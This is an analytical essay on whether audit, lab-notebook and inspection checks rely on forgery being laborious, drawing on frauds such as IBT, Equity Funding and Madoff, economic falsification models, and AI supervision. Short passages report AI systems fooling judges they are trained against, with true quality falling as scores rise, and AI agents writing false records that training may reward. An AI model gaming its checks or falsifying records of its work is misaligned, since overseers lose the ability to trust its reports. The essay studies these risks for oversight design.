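# Do record-keeping checks depend on forgery costing more than honest work?

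## The claim and the record-keeping institutions it is about

Regulators, auditors and courts often depend on expert work that they can neither repeat nor judge, so they ask the expert to keep records and then check them. One explanation of why this works is that faking a consistent record takes a person more labour than doing the work honestly. Software that can write consistent documents with almost no labour puts that explanation in doubt.

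Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), of Northbrook, Illinois, was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States in the 1970s. It ran about 22,000 toxicology studies, more than a third of all tests done by the country's private laboratories. A long study meant feeding a chemical to rats for two years, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no means of repeating such work. Until the mid-1970s, authorities mostly accepted safety reports without question, according to *Development in the 1970s*, a short history by RQA, an association for research quality. In 1976, FDA inspectors on a routine visit found discrepancies between IBT's reports and the raw data behind them, according to *Testing fraud* (2005) by Monsanto, which had been IBT's largest customer. The inspectors could notice the mismatch without knowing whether any chemical caused tumours.

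Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist at IBT, later testified that nobody had weighed the rats at certain intervals in the studies of PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals. He said he plotted the weights he could find, and his superior, Paul Wright, made up the missing ones "out of his head". In 1983 a court found Wright and two other former officials guilty of mail fraud. Two of the three had also made false statements to the government, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. The FDA had already written a code of Good Laboratory Practice, which became law in June 1979, according to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*.

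Inventing a weight takes seconds, and the fraud stayed easy as long as outsiders read only the reports. A more careful forger would have filled in the raw data sheets as well. The economic explanation depends on questions like whether that would have taken more work than weighing the rats.

### How ledgers, notebooks and logs should work

In double-entry bookkeeping a firm enters every transaction twice, as a debit to one account and a credit to another. A sale of £500 on credit adds £500 to what the customer owes and £500 to sales. Total debits must equal total credits, so comparing the totals will show that a clerk forgot half an entry, but it won't reveal an invented sale entered in both accounts.

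To catch invented entries, auditors check the ledger against its vouchers, meaning the receipts, invoices and authorisations for each entry. Teaching notes from Rajdhani College stress that the auditor must also be satisfied that someone properly authorised the transaction. ICPAK's *Audit Evidence*, a manual from the Kenyan accountants' institute, ranks evidence from outside the firm above evidence from within it. The best-known outside evidence is the confirmation, an auditor's direct request to an outside party to verify a balance or transaction. The accounting firm KPM distinguishes a positive confirmation, in which the customer or bank confirms the balance on a form, from a negative one, which calls for a reply only if the figure is wrong. An auditor who gets no reply to a negative confirmation cannot tell whether the recipient agreed or never opened the letter.

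In the first known published account of double entry, printed in 1494, the friar Luca Pacioli told merchants to number every page, because a cheat could otherwise tear out a leaf and the dates would still run in order. He also praised the custom, followed by merchants in Perugia, of taking new books to a public officer. The officer's clerk registered the books, their page counts and the person who would write in them, and then attached a seal. Pacioli knew of merchants who kept two sets of books, one to show to buyers and one to show to sellers. Registration made it harder to keep a second set, although writing a false entry took no more work than before.

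The rules for laboratory notebooks are mainly meant to stop scientists from altering their records later. The University of York warns that people can remove, insert or swap pages in loose-leaf and spiral notebooks, and that computer records and their dates are easy to alter. Indiana University recommends ink, numbered pages and little white space, with a dated signature straight after each entry so that nobody can add to it later. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) wants at least one person who is not an inventor to sign every page as "read and understood". Oregon State University's *Proper Maintenance of a Laboratory Notebook* recommends that this witness understand the work without contributing to it, and sign daily if possible and at least weekly.

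Much of this practice serves patent disputes, in which two parties may each claim to have invented something first. In *Allen v. Blaisdell et al* (1952), the US Court of Customs and Patent Appeals (CCPA) held that no inventor, however honest, could win such a dispute on his word alone. Without that rule, the judges wrote, "fraud and perjury" might virtually destroy the patent system. A later CCPA opinion added that the evidence corroborating an inventor's account must not depend solely on the inventor.

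A witness who signs a notebook page "read and understood" vouches only for having read it, not for having seen the experiment. A scientist who made up results every evening and wrote them in ink on numbered pages would still have a notebook in perfect order. But the binding and the dates commit authors to what they record, true or false, before they know what others will check or how things will turn out, because nobody can change the record later unnoticed.

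Evidence that an experiment took place has to come from someone other than the experimenter. In one dispute over work done in March 1954, a DuPont chemist had mixed titanium tetrachloride with aluminium in his own laboratory and taken the mixture to the company's High Pressure Laboratory, where three other people wrote the notebook entries. Those entries were an independent record, meaning one made and kept by someone whose entries the experimenter cannot alter, although everyone involved worked for the same company. Courts do not require such witnesses to know every detail. In a 2023 ruling summarised by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it was enough that co-workers had seen a successful prototype, even without knowing its exact configuration.

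An inspection log is simpler than either. A technician checks a valve or a refrigerator, writes down the result and the time, and signs. The signature ties a named person to a statement about a particular moment, so somebody can be punished if the statement proves false. An outside inspector can also look for missing entries, or for one person signing in two places at once. But ticking a box takes seconds whether or not the check took place. Quimbee's *United States v. Automated Medical Laboratories, Inc*, a case summary, describes a plasma centre where the company's own compliance team often told employees to falsify records so that the FDA would not find violations. Employees reported the scheme, and the company was convicted of conspiracy and three counts of making and using false documents.

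### The generator–verifier gap

People who want to supervise AI systems face a version of the FDA's problem. They usually start from the generator–verifier gap, the difference in difficulty between producing work and judging whether it is good. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the gap to search, because a generator has to find a solution among many possibilities, while a verifier only has to test one candidate. The gap is measurable even in difficult mathematics. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), researchers had three language models check their own solutions step by step and compared the results with human annotations. On all but a few problems, each model judged a larger share of steps accurately than it had solved correctly.

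*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a good verifier: its verdicts track the truth, checking an answer takes far less work than generating one, and a system trained to satisfy the verifier cannot systematically fool it. According to the paper, such verifiers exist only for formal proofs, program execution and the rules of games. Human raters and AI judges fail the last condition when a system is trained hard enough to satisfy them.

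The same paper works out the price of an imperfect judge in a mild case. Suppose a supervisor draws *N* candidate answers and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. If the judge's scores correlate with true quality at ρ, the expected gain in true quality is

ρ × E[max<sub>N</sub>],

where E[max<sub>N</sub>] is the expected gain under a perfect judge. In a simulation with ρ = 0.5 and 4,096 candidates, the imperfect judge delivered 50.2 per cent of the perfect judge's gain. Training against a fixed judge can go further wrong: in earlier experiments that the paper cites, the judge's scores kept rising while true quality peaked and then fell.

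The gap also varies with training. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), models verified facts better than they produced them only within a certain range of exposure to those facts in training. How strong a verifier has to be depends on the task. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, a model of the same size from a different family checked answers as well as a much stronger model did. On open-ended retrieval, the stronger checker helped.

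A supervisor may have no reliable way to grade a research plan or a piece of medical advice, but she can still ask for a record of how the system arrived at it, and check that. Ledgers, notebooks and logs are attractive precedents because checking whether certain things happened is easier than judging whether the work is good. However, checking takes little effort only once a specification of what counts as correct exists, as *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues, and writing the specification is itself work of the harder, generative kind. A gap in a rat's weight chart, for example, is visible because a study plan fixed the weighing days.

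### Three strengths of the claim

The honest-work cost is the cost of doing the task that a record describes. The forging cost is the cost of producing a false record that passes the checks applied to it. That cost depends on the checks, so the same false report costs more to forge for a reader who asks to see the raw data than for one who reads only the summary.

The **strong version** of the claim is that forging a record costs more than doing the work honestly. If so, cheating saves nothing, and the check would work even without penalties.

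The **middle version** of the claim is that forging may cost less than honest work, but still costs enough that, together with the risk of punishment, it is not worthwhile. Economists write this as an inequality between the gain from faking and its expected total cost.

The **weak version** is only that the cost of forgery rises with the number of records that must agree. It can be true even if forgery remains far cheaper than honest work.

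The strong version of the claim is hard to test because its defenders can answer any example of a cheap, successful forgery by saying that the checks were too lax. That reply is fair in any single case, but if defenders can always use it, the claim becomes true by definition. A proper test has to specify the checks first and then compare the cost of forgery with the cost of honest work.

People have long believed versions of this claim. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, for example, remarked that the disorder of nature is hard to imitate. Recent statements of the claim mostly come from writers who think AI has removed the protection that the effort of forging once gave. Arpit Bhatia, in *The Forgery Is Free*, writes that false claims to music rights had "one natural predator: effort", and that forgery can no longer be assumed to take effort. Bhatia's company sells a record-keeping system for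 music rights, and he concedes that no public dataset yet measures machine-made ownership claims at scale.

In *AI makes fraud scaleable*, the physicist Jorge Quintanilla applies the argument to science. His example is Jan Hendrik Schön, whose series of invented breakthroughs in electronics began to be exposed in 2002, when two researchers noticed identical plots in separate papers, the result of reused data. Quintanilla argues that a forger with generative AI could produce fresh data for every paper, and that journals would gain little by asking for full data sets. This is a good argument against relying on comparisons among a forger's own papers, but it does not address what happens when another laboratory repeats the measurement.

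### Internal and external consistency

Internal consistency is agreement among the parts of a record that one party controls. External consistency is agreement between a record and things its author does not control, such as a bank's books or a second measurement. Suppose a manufacturer writes in its books that an outside haulier delivered 40 pumps to a builder on 3 March and that the builder paid for them in April, but no delivery took place.

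| Record or fact | Who controls it | What it would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Sales order and invoice | Manufacturer | 40 pumps, same price and customer |
| Delivery note | Manufacturer | Dispatch on 3 March |
| Stock records | Manufacturer | 40 fewer pumps |
| Ledger | Manufacturer | The sale, the builder's debt, the April payment |
| Sales commission | Manufacturer | A payment to whoever made the sale |
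| Purchase order and receipt for goods | Builder | The same order, and 40 pumps arriving |
| Builder's ledger | Builder | A debt to the manufacturer, then a payment |
| Job sheet and vehicle log | Haulier | A trip on 3 March |
| Bank statements | Two banks | Money leaving one account and reaching the other |
| The pumps | Nobody's paperwork | An empty space in the warehouse |

Forging the records in the first five rows only takes writing. An auditor can compare those records in ten different pairs, but the forger does not have to make each pair agree separately, because he makes up one story and copies its details into each document. Even by hand, this is less work than it looks to the person checking, and it takes very little work with a program that fills in all the documents from one set of invented facts.

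For the remaining rows, the manufacturer needs an accomplice, a break-in, or a way to intercept the auditor's question. It also has to hide 40 pumps. An honest firm gets the outside records without extra work, because a real delivery produces them. FindLaw's *Patent Infringement* quotes the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit on the "ubiquitous paper trail of virtually all commercial activity" to explain why judges distrust a story with no documents behind it.

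This suggests a rival to all three versions of the claim, which is that the hard part of forgery was always getting a false document into files that someone else keeps, not writing it. Someone who holds this view could cite the insurer Equity Funding, whose staff fabricated policyholders' files by hand, and the auditors and patent judges who put outside evidence first when all forgery was still manual. The weak version depends on the number of records, whereas the rival view depends on how many separate people and organisations keep them. The two differ over AI, which lets a forger produce a tenth matching invoice with almost no effort but does not help get a bank to record a payment it never received.

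The rival view also has a weakness, because an outside record can be faked before it reaches the auditor. Thomson Reuters' *Why AI is raising the stakes for bank confirmations* lists forged bank statements and fake audit confirmations among the evidence that is becoming easier and cheaper to produce. Thomson Reuters has a commercial interest in electronic confirmation, but the point still holds. An auditor who accepts a bank statement attached to the client's email is relying on a document the client controls, even if it carries the bank's letterhead.

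## Economic models of costly and free falsification

The three versions of the claim differ in how much they leave to punishment. Suppose an inspector can either do an inspection or invent the report. Call the honest-work cost *w* and the forging cost *f*. A false report that passes the routine checks may still come to light later, because a colleague talks or somebody repeats the measurement. Call the probability of that *p*, and the penalty *F*. The honest inspector spends *w*. The forger spends *f* and can expect to lose *pF* on average, so forging does not pay when

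*w* − *f* ≤ *pF*.

The left side is what the forger saves, and the right side is the expected penalty. If an inspector who is caught also loses the fee for the job, *F* includes that fee.

Under the strong version of the claim, *f* is at least as large as *w*, so the condition holds even if nobody catches a forger. Proof-of-learning, a way to prove that someone trained an AI model, was intended to meet this version. Under the middle version, *f* is smaller than *w*, and the expected penalty has to cover the difference. The table shows how likely detection must be when honest work costs 100.

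| Forging cost | Detection needed if the penalty is 1,000 | Detection needed if the penalty is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2% | 40% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 198%, which is impossible |

With the large penalty, cheap forgery makes checking more expensive but still workable. If a back-check, meaning a repeat of the original measurement by a second party, costs as much as the original work, the average cost of checking rises from 2 to 9.90 per report. It would reach only 10 if forgery were free, because a 10 per cent chance of detection would still be enough to deter it. A checker who cannot afford to check more than the original 2 per cent of reports would have to raise the penalty to 4,950.

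With the small penalty, no amount of checking deters the cheap forgery, because the forger saves 99 and loses only 50 even if detection is certain. So a fall in the cost of forging does the most harm where penalties were already low and the labour of forging was the main deterrent.

AI can also lower the cost of honest work. If software can do a 100-unit job for 5 units and fake it for 1, the forger saves only 4, and with the large penalty a 0.4 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter forgery. Forgery is harder to deter in jobs where AI can write the record but can't do the work. A language model can produce two years of plausible rat weights, for example, but somebody still has to weigh the rats.

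### Who pays the penalty when an AI system writes the record

The condition assumes that whoever chooses between working and forging also bears the penalty. This is still true when an employee asks a chatbot for a false log and signs it. It is less clearly true when a company lets an AI agent do a job and write the record unsupervised. The agent has no money or liberty to lose, so the penalty has to fall on the company or on the person who signs.

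A penalty on the company deters forgery only indirectly, by making it worthwhile to supervise the agent. If a court is lenient because no human knew about the false record, or if the company has assets of only 50, the case belongs in the right-hand column of the table. The agent's developer can also penalise false records during training, but this discourages only the kinds of forgery the developer catches, and training may reward the rest.

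### Contracts that depend on somebody's report

Economists have studied a similar problem in loans and insurance, where one party knows how much money there is and the other must rely on a figure that may be false. *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) models two people, one with a certain income and one with an uncertain income, who agree to share the risk. Both can see a figure for the uncertain income, but the person who earns it can falsify that figure at a cost.

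The simplest case is one in which misstating income by one unit always costs *g*. Suppose the contract requires a payment *t*(*y*) when reported income is *y*. Someone who earns *y* but reports *d* units less saves *t*(*y*) − *t*(*y* − *d*) and spends *gd* on the deception. Telling the truth is the better course only if

*t*(*y*) − *t*(*y* − *d*) ≤ *gd*,

so the payment can rise by at most *g* for each extra unit of reported income. If hiding a pound costs 30p, an investor can claim up to 30 per cent of reported profits without giving the owner a reason to lie. Payments on profits of £1,000 and £600 can then differ by at most £120. If hiding money costs nothing, *g* is zero and the payment cannot depend on the report at all.

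Lacker and Weinberg allowed for more general falsification costs. For a broad class of these costs, the best contract that never gives anyone a reason to falsify has a flat payment over low incomes. Above that range, the payment rises by less than one unit for each unit of income. They also found that the best contract overall may leave a person with a reason to falsify, because the cost of preventing all falsification can exceed the benefit.

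People who know that reports are easy to fake will stop making payments depend on them. Fraud might then be rare, but only because the reports have become useless.

Lacker's 1991 article *Why Is There Debt?* considers the case where hiding is free. A farmer borrows wheat in the spring and repays it after an uncertain autumn harvest. He can secretly eat any part of the crop and show the lender the rest. A repayment that rose with the harvest would always tempt him to show less, so their best option is a fixed repayment. It can't be larger than the worst possible harvest, so the farmer may not be able to borrow as much as he would like.

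Collateral overcomes this limit. Suppose the agreed repayment is 50 bushels and the harvest is either 80 or 30. If the farmer shows only 30, he hands over all 30 plus tools he values at 20 bushels. Hiding 50 bushels of a good harvest then gains him nothing, because he still gives up 50 in value. The lender doesn't have to find the hidden wheat, or even suspect that it exists, because anyone who reports a bad harvest loses the tools, honest or not. This is hard on the honest farmer, especially as the tools may be worth much less to the lender than to him.

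In Lacker's model, the farmer can hide wheat, but he cannot display wheat that he doesn't have. Likewise, a borrower can prove that he has money in a bank, but not that he has none elsewhere. So even when writing a false record takes no effort, some false claims can still be hard to support. Someone can easily write that 40 pumps left a warehouse, but a visitor can ask to see the empty space, which a written record cannot provide.

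### Paying to look

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, makes the opposite assumption, that lying costs nothing but someone can pay to establish the truth. A firm knows what its project has earned, but its investor does not. Under the best contract, the firm pays a fixed sum and is not audited unless it declares that it cannot pay. An audit then reveals the true earnings, and the firm pays less than the fixed sum. A firm that has the money gains nothing by claiming that it cannot pay, since the audit would find the money.

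A bond with bankruptcy works roughly this way. An insurance policy with an excess is similar, because the insurer examines only losses large enough to claim for. In Townsend's model, the firm formally bears the cost of the audit, though the terms of the deal can shift it to the investor.

In Lacker and Weinberg's model, protection comes from the cost of falsifying and vanishes when that cost reaches zero. Townsend's model doesn't depend on the forger's labour, so free forgery changes nothing as long as an audit still reveals the truth at an affordable cost. However, Townsend assumed that audits never make mistakes, and that assumption may not hold when an audit consists of reading the firm's own documents and those documents are easy to fake.

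Townsend also showed that auditing at random can work better than auditing every case in a given range. The deterrence condition likewise requires only that the inspector face some chance of a check. Regulators in Gujarat, India, used random back-checks in a field experiment on pollution audits.

### Designing a test that people will cheat on

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, asked what test a regulator should use to pass or fail applicants who can secretly falsify its inputs. Their main example is vehicle emissions, because some manufacturers have used "defeat devices" that make cars cleaner only during tests.

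Each car's score is how far it beats the legal limit, so a car complies if it scores zero or above. Approval is worth 1 to the manufacturer. In one of the paper's illustrations, scores are spread evenly from −3 to 2, and making a car look *d* units cleaner costs γ × *d*/(1 + *d*), where γ sets how expensive cheating is.

When γ = 2, if the regulator passed every car that scored zero or more, a dirty car at −0.5 would need to gain 0.5 units. That would cost about 0.67, less than approval is worth, so its maker would cheat and the car would pass. The regulator can prevent this by requiring a score of 1. The dirty car would then need to gain 1.5 units, which would cost 1.2, more than approval is worth, so its maker wouldn't cheat. A clean car at 0.5 would need to gain only 0.5 units, so its maker would cheat and the car would pass, as it should. Under this standard, every clean car passes and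 every dirty car fails.

The paper calls this productive falsification because makers of clean cars correct the test's excessive strictness by cheating. It is still wasteful, since makers of legal cars spend money to make them look cleaner than they are.

Cheaper cheating requires a different test, as the paper's formulas show:

| Cost scale γ | Score the test demands for the best chance of passing | Clean cars that pass | Cars just short of the limit that pass | Cars one unit short that pass |
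|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 13% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 13% | 5% |
| 0 | None works | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At γ = 1.3, even the top score of 2 is not strict enough to prevent cheating. Faking it costs the maker of a car just short of the limit about 0.87, leaving a profit of 0.13. If the regulator failed every such car that took the test honestly, all of their makers would cheat and pass. The regulator therefore knowingly approves 13 per cent of these dirty cars at random, which removes the advantage of cheating, and fails the other 87 per cent.

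At γ = 1, cheating costs so little that even the makers of the dirtiest cars would try it if success guaranteed approval. The regulator therefore has to make success less valuable by failing one clean car in five. If cheating is free, the regulator learns nothing from the results. It must then treat all cars alike and, in this example, reject them all, because the average car exceeds the limit.

In this model, Perez-Richet and Skreta's cost of falsification includes expected fines, damage to reputation and the discomfort of lying, as well as the labour of forging. In the terms of the deterrence condition, it is closer to *f* + *pF* than to *f* alone, so it stays above zero even when software writes false records for free, as long as fines and exposure remain possible.

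Detection can also help without fines. A regulator may be able to tell how much cheating is going on, for instance because too many cars score well, and treat a good score as weaker evidence. A test with many grades can use this information, since more cheating turns more of the passing grades into failing ones. An earlier version of *Test Design under Falsification* (Skreta and Perez-Richet, 2021) shows that a regulator with this information can always secure at least half the benefit of knowing the truth, but proves this only for two kinds of car, good and bad. When cheating is free, no other kind of test in the paper's model gives the regulator any useful information.

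### Secrets that many people have to keep

The labour that goes into a forgery may also matter because the people who do it can reveal it. Henrik Kleven, Claus Thustrup Kreiner and Emmanuel Saez made this argument about tax in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* A large firm that wants to understate its wages needs its employees to cooperate. Any of them can report the firm, out of conscience or after a quarrel, and can point to the firm's business records as evidence.

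If each of *N* people who know a secret leaks it with probability *e*, and they act independently, the secret holds with probability

(1 − *e*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If *e* is 2 per cent, a secret shared by 100 people has a 13 per cent chance of being kept, while one shared by five has a 90 per cent chance. Leaks therefore add to *p* in the deterrence condition. With a penalty of 1,000, a forger faces an expected loss of 867 if 100 people know, even without an audit, so forging to save 100 would not be worthwhile even if the forgery itself were free. If five people know, the expected loss is 96, slightly too little to deter a forger who saves 99.

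Replacing 95 clerks with a program therefore saves a forger their wages, which lowers *f*, and cuts the chance of a leak from 87 per cent to about 10 per cent. The chance of a leak would fall even if the clerks had worked for nothing, which suggests that a fraud like Equity Funding's was risky for its organisers partly because so many people had to help.

The formula probably exaggerates how much harder a forgery is to keep secret when more people are involved. Forgers choose accomplices they trust, pay them for silence and threaten them, and people who see that nobody else is talking may keep quiet too. Some clerks may not realise that what they are typing is false. On the other hand, the secret has to last, and if the 2 per cent is a yearly risk, five people have only a 36 per cent chance of keeping it for ten years.

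Software can replace only accomplices who write, not a bank employee or a haulier whose own records would have to back up the story. A forger who uses a commercial AI service may also leave a record of the requests with the provider, which investigators may be able to obtain, but a forger who runs a model on a private computer can delete the logs.

### Signals when text costs almost nothing

Job applications offer some evidence of what happens when writing becomes easy. Although they are not records of work, employers read them for a similar reason. The economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling holds that a difficult action can reveal ability if it is easier for able people than for others. A carefully tailored letter was such a signal as long as it took time to write.

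Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short contracts. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted its job post, and click data to measure how long the worker had spent on it. Before AI writing tools spread, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the bid by $26. Tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After the tools spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

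A further simulation removed all written signals from the older market. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Yet employers' overall gains from trade barely changed, because lower wages roughly made up for worse hires. Most of the loss fell on workers. The simulated employers can't develop new ways of judging people, so these figures show what happens if nothing replaces the letters.

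Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an AI letter-writing tool that a platform gave to some of its workers. After the tool was introduced, the correlation between tailoring letters and getting callbacks fell by 52 per cent, and the drop was larger among experienced employers. Employers partly made up for this by putting more weight on work histories, which are harder to invent than letters because they depend on past clients and on records that the platform keeps. But work histories may be a poor substitute, since Galdin and Silbert estimated that workers' visible characteristics, including their reputation on the platform, accounted for only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability.

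Employers could respond by asking for more writing, but that can make things worse. Suppose recognition as a strong applicant is worth 100, and a page of polished text costs a weak applicant 10 and a strong one 5. Requiring ten pages is enough to deter weak applicants, and it costs strong ones 50. If AI cuts the costs per page to 4 and 3, deterring weak applicants takes 25 pages, which cost strong ones 75 even though each page is cheaper. Strong applicants' total cost depends on the ratio between the two costs per page. As that ratio approaches one, they spend nearly the whole reward proving that they deserve it.

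Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, reaches the same conclusion in a fuller model that includes the companies selling the AI. The model distinguishes written output from "hard signals", such as a supervised work trial, that AI can't easily substitute for. Easier imitation can lower total welfare because the burden of extra writing can outweigh the savings from AI. This can happen even after counting the AI companies' profits, and even if employers still identify every strong applicant correctly. An auditor who responds to easier forgery by demanding ten more documents may impose the same kind of waste on honest firms.

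In Vaccari's model, strong applicants turn to hard signals first. If trials are long enough to deter imitators, strong applicants can prove their ability without buying AI writing, and they add it only when the trials on offer are too short. However, requiring employers to offer somewhat more supervised testing can leave them knowing less than before, because a monopoly AI provider may stop serving strong applicants, who stood out, and start serving weak ones, who can then blend in. This result is theoretical and depends on particular assumptions, and Vaccari does not test it on data.

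## Accounting frauds and the labour that false books took

Equity Funding Corporation of America sold life insurance and shares in investment funds from Los Angeles. At the end of 1972, a few months before the company went bankrupt, its insurance subsidiary listed $3.2 billion of life insurance in force, about $2.1 billion of it fictitious. The fraud grew while the company was moving its accounts from clerks to a computer, so the case gives some idea of how much the labour of forgery had mattered. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975) explains how staff falsified the books and which audit checks could have caught them.

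The company's main product combined a loan with insurance. A customer might buy $1,000 of fund shares, pledge them as security for a $400 loan, and spend the loan on the first year's premium for a life insurance policy. One subsidiary sold the policies and kept the loan records, while another, Equity Funding Life, issued the insurance. Staff falsified the books of both.

### Loans without files

The false loans may have started as early as 1964. Staff at the sales subsidiary wrote journal entries that increased the total customers owed and the commission the company had supposedly earned. They made almost no documents to support these entries. The individual borrowers' accounts did not add up to the new total, and no records existed of the shares that the extra borrowers should have pledged. Fictitious loans came to $34 million, or 49 per cent of the loans on the books, at the end of 1971,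 and $61 million, or 61 per cent, a year later.

During the audit of the 1972 accounts, staff had to give the auditors a list of individual loans that matched the total. They had the computer repeat the genuine loans, about two and a half times each on average, until the list was long enough. To hide the repeats, they left out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number. Staff could produce a real file with a real signature for any line an auditor picked.

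The trick could fail if the auditors picked the same loan twice, but that was not very likely. If there were 5,000 genuine loans, half listed twice and half three times, an auditor who drew 50 lines at random would have about a one-in-seven chance of picking any loan more than once. When this happened, staff reportedly produced the papers for another loan with the same balance and the same last three digits, or forged papers.

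The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants recommended that auditors control the preparation of such a list and include full names and account numbers in it. Sorting that list by account number would put the repeats next to each other. The forgers' crude list had worked because they could choose what to leave out.

### Policies made on request

The false insurance policies began in 1969. Equity Funding Life sold most of them to other insurers, known as reinsurers, which paid cash up front and took on the risk of future claims. For each $100 of first-year premium, the company received about $80 in cash. In later years it had to pass the customers' premiums on to the reinsurers, although the customers did not exist.

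This made the fraud grow. In a simplified example, the company invents policies worth $100 in annual premiums and receives $80. If it claims that 85 per cent of the customers renew, it owes the reinsurers $85 in the second year and needs about $106 of new false premiums to raise the money. At the same renewal rate, it owes about $163 in the third year and needs about $203 in new false premiums. The company also paid state taxes on the false premiums, and saving clerical work could not reduce those taxes or the payments to reinsurers.

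Writing false policies was much easier than selling real ones. A real sale needed a customer, an agent and often a medical report, and the commission paid to the sales subsidiary roughly equalled the first year's premium. Staff apparently made supporting papers for the false policies only when auditors asked for them. They then forged applications, policies and medical reports, or showed the auditors papers from real policies that had ended.

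Forging files only when auditors asked for them saved a lot of labour. If a convincing file takes four hours to forge, then files for 10,000 false policies take 40,000 hours. But if the auditors ask for only 100 of those files, the forgers need 400 hours, an average of less than two and a half minutes per false policy. Sampling reduces the forger's work in the same proportion as the auditor's, if the forger can wait to see which files the auditor wants.

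### Rebuilding a year of journals

False policies entered all at once would have looked suspicious. In 1972, and perhaps earlier, staff used the computer to rebuild the insurer's journals, policy files and general ledger for the whole year, so the false policies appeared to come in at a normal pace. They also adjusted commissions, medical fees and credit-report costs to match the number of policies, and invented a plausible pattern of cancellations and deaths.

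According to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, staff could have done this by hand, but with "an enormous amount of clerical work". This is the best evidence in the case that labour mattered. But the institute's committee found that the computer was not essential to the fraud. The main falsifications were journal entries prepared by hand, and the computer mostly helped to conceal them. Without it, the managers might have hired more clerks, invented fewer policies, or risked keeping less careful books.

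They were already taking that chance elsewhere. A genuine sale of the combined product produced matching entries in the two subsidiaries' ledgers, because the sales company owed the insurer a premium and the insurer owed the sales company a commission. The false loans and false policies did not match in kind or amount, because staff had inflated the two sets of books separately and never made them agree.

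The mismatch left unexplained balances between the companies. Regulators did not count money owed by affiliates towards the capital an insurer must hold, so these balances had to disappear before the end of each year. At the end of 1971, the parent company sent the insurer $16 million in cash and recorded the payment as an investment. The next year it claimed to pay $24 million in bonds that did not exist. An auditor who compared the two ledgers could have found that their premiums and commissions disagreed, but the forgers only had to reconcile records that somebody was going to compare.

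### How the company answered the auditors' letters

Equity Funding got past several of its auditors' confirmation checks without breaking into anyone else's files. When the auditors wanted to write to a borrower who was only a duplicate entry on the loan list, staff reportedly addressed the letter to a colleague or friend, who sent back the answer the auditors expected.

The false bonds needed more preparation. The insurer claimed that American National Bank and Trust in Chicago was holding them. Its staff rented an office at another Chicago address under the name "American National Trust" and sent letters there addressed to "American National Bank", so that postal workers would get used to delivering them. When the auditors wanted the bank to confirm the bonds, company staff prepared the request, addressed it to the rented office, and gave it to the auditors to post.

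An officer of the company travelled to Chicago to receive the auditors' confirmation letter. When nothing came for several days, the conspirators feared that the letter had gone to the real bank, but the auditors had forgotten to post it. When it arrived, an officer apparently signed the confirmation and returned it. For the cost of an office, some stamps and a journey, the company had outside evidence for $24 million of bonds. The auditors could have prevented this by looking up the bank's address themselves.

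Other false assets would have been harder to expose by letter. Equity Funding recorded debts of $12.7 million from a firm in Panama and $9.1 million from one in Liechtenstein, both of which it secretly controlled. A bank that supposedly held another investment was its subsidiary. Replies from the correct addresses could still have been worthless as evidence, since the senders answered to Equity Funding. The institute's committee thought that customary audit procedures might well have failed here.

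Real outsiders gave better evidence. In late March 1973, after a tip from the insurer's employees, the auditors telephoned people on suspicious lists of policyholders. Only six of the 35 they reached confirmed that they had the policies shown in the company's books, according to *Those daring young con men of equity funding* (Robertson, 1973), an article in Fortune. Auditors had not usually contacted policyholders this way, because a policy is a promise to pay future claims and they did not expect a company to exaggerate what it owed. But reinsurance had made each additional policy a source of immediate income.

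Equity Funding claimed in a prospectus that it had sold $226.3 million of life insurance in 1966, mostly policies of the Pennsylvania Life Insurance Company. Pennsylvania Life, in its own prospectus, put the amount sold by Equity Funding at only $58.6 million. Both figures were public for years, but as Robertson reported, it seems that no auditor or regulator noticed the difference before the financial weekly Barron's published it in April 1973.

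### The people who knew

The fraud came out because Ronald Secrist, a former officer of Equity Funding, told the securities analyst Raymond Dirks on 6 March 1973 that the company's assets were vastly overstated. Dirks questioned other employees, some of whom supported Secrist's account. He passed the story on to investors, who began selling their shares, and the company filed for bankruptcy on 5 April. The US Supreme Court recounted these events in *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), a case about whether Dirks had broken the law by sharing the information.

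According to the court, a grand jury charged 22 people, including many of the company's officers and directors, and all of them pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial. More people probably took part or knew. A secret shared so widely is likely to leak, as the model of accomplices predicts. But Secrist also said that employees had taken similar allegations to regulators, who had failed to act. A leak raises the chance of detection only if the person who hears it checks it.

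### Madoff's printed trades and McKesson's typed ones

Bernard Madoff, a New York investment manager, confessed in December 2008 that his investment business was a fraud. For many years he had claimed to trade shares for his clients, but had paid withdrawals with other clients' deposits. His staff looked up past share prices, picked trades that would have earned the desired returns, and used a computer to print matching trade confirmations and account statements. In a 2009 complaint against two of his programmers, the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that their software had also produced false trading records, stock records and Depository Trust Company reports. A jury later convicted both programmers.

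A client who compared Madoff's statements with a newspaper would have found that the prices matched, because his staff had copied them from real markets. The match proved only that somebody could have traded at those prices. To find out whether Madoff had done so, a checker needed an independent record of his holdings. DTC, which holds shares for banks and brokers and records who owns them, kept one.

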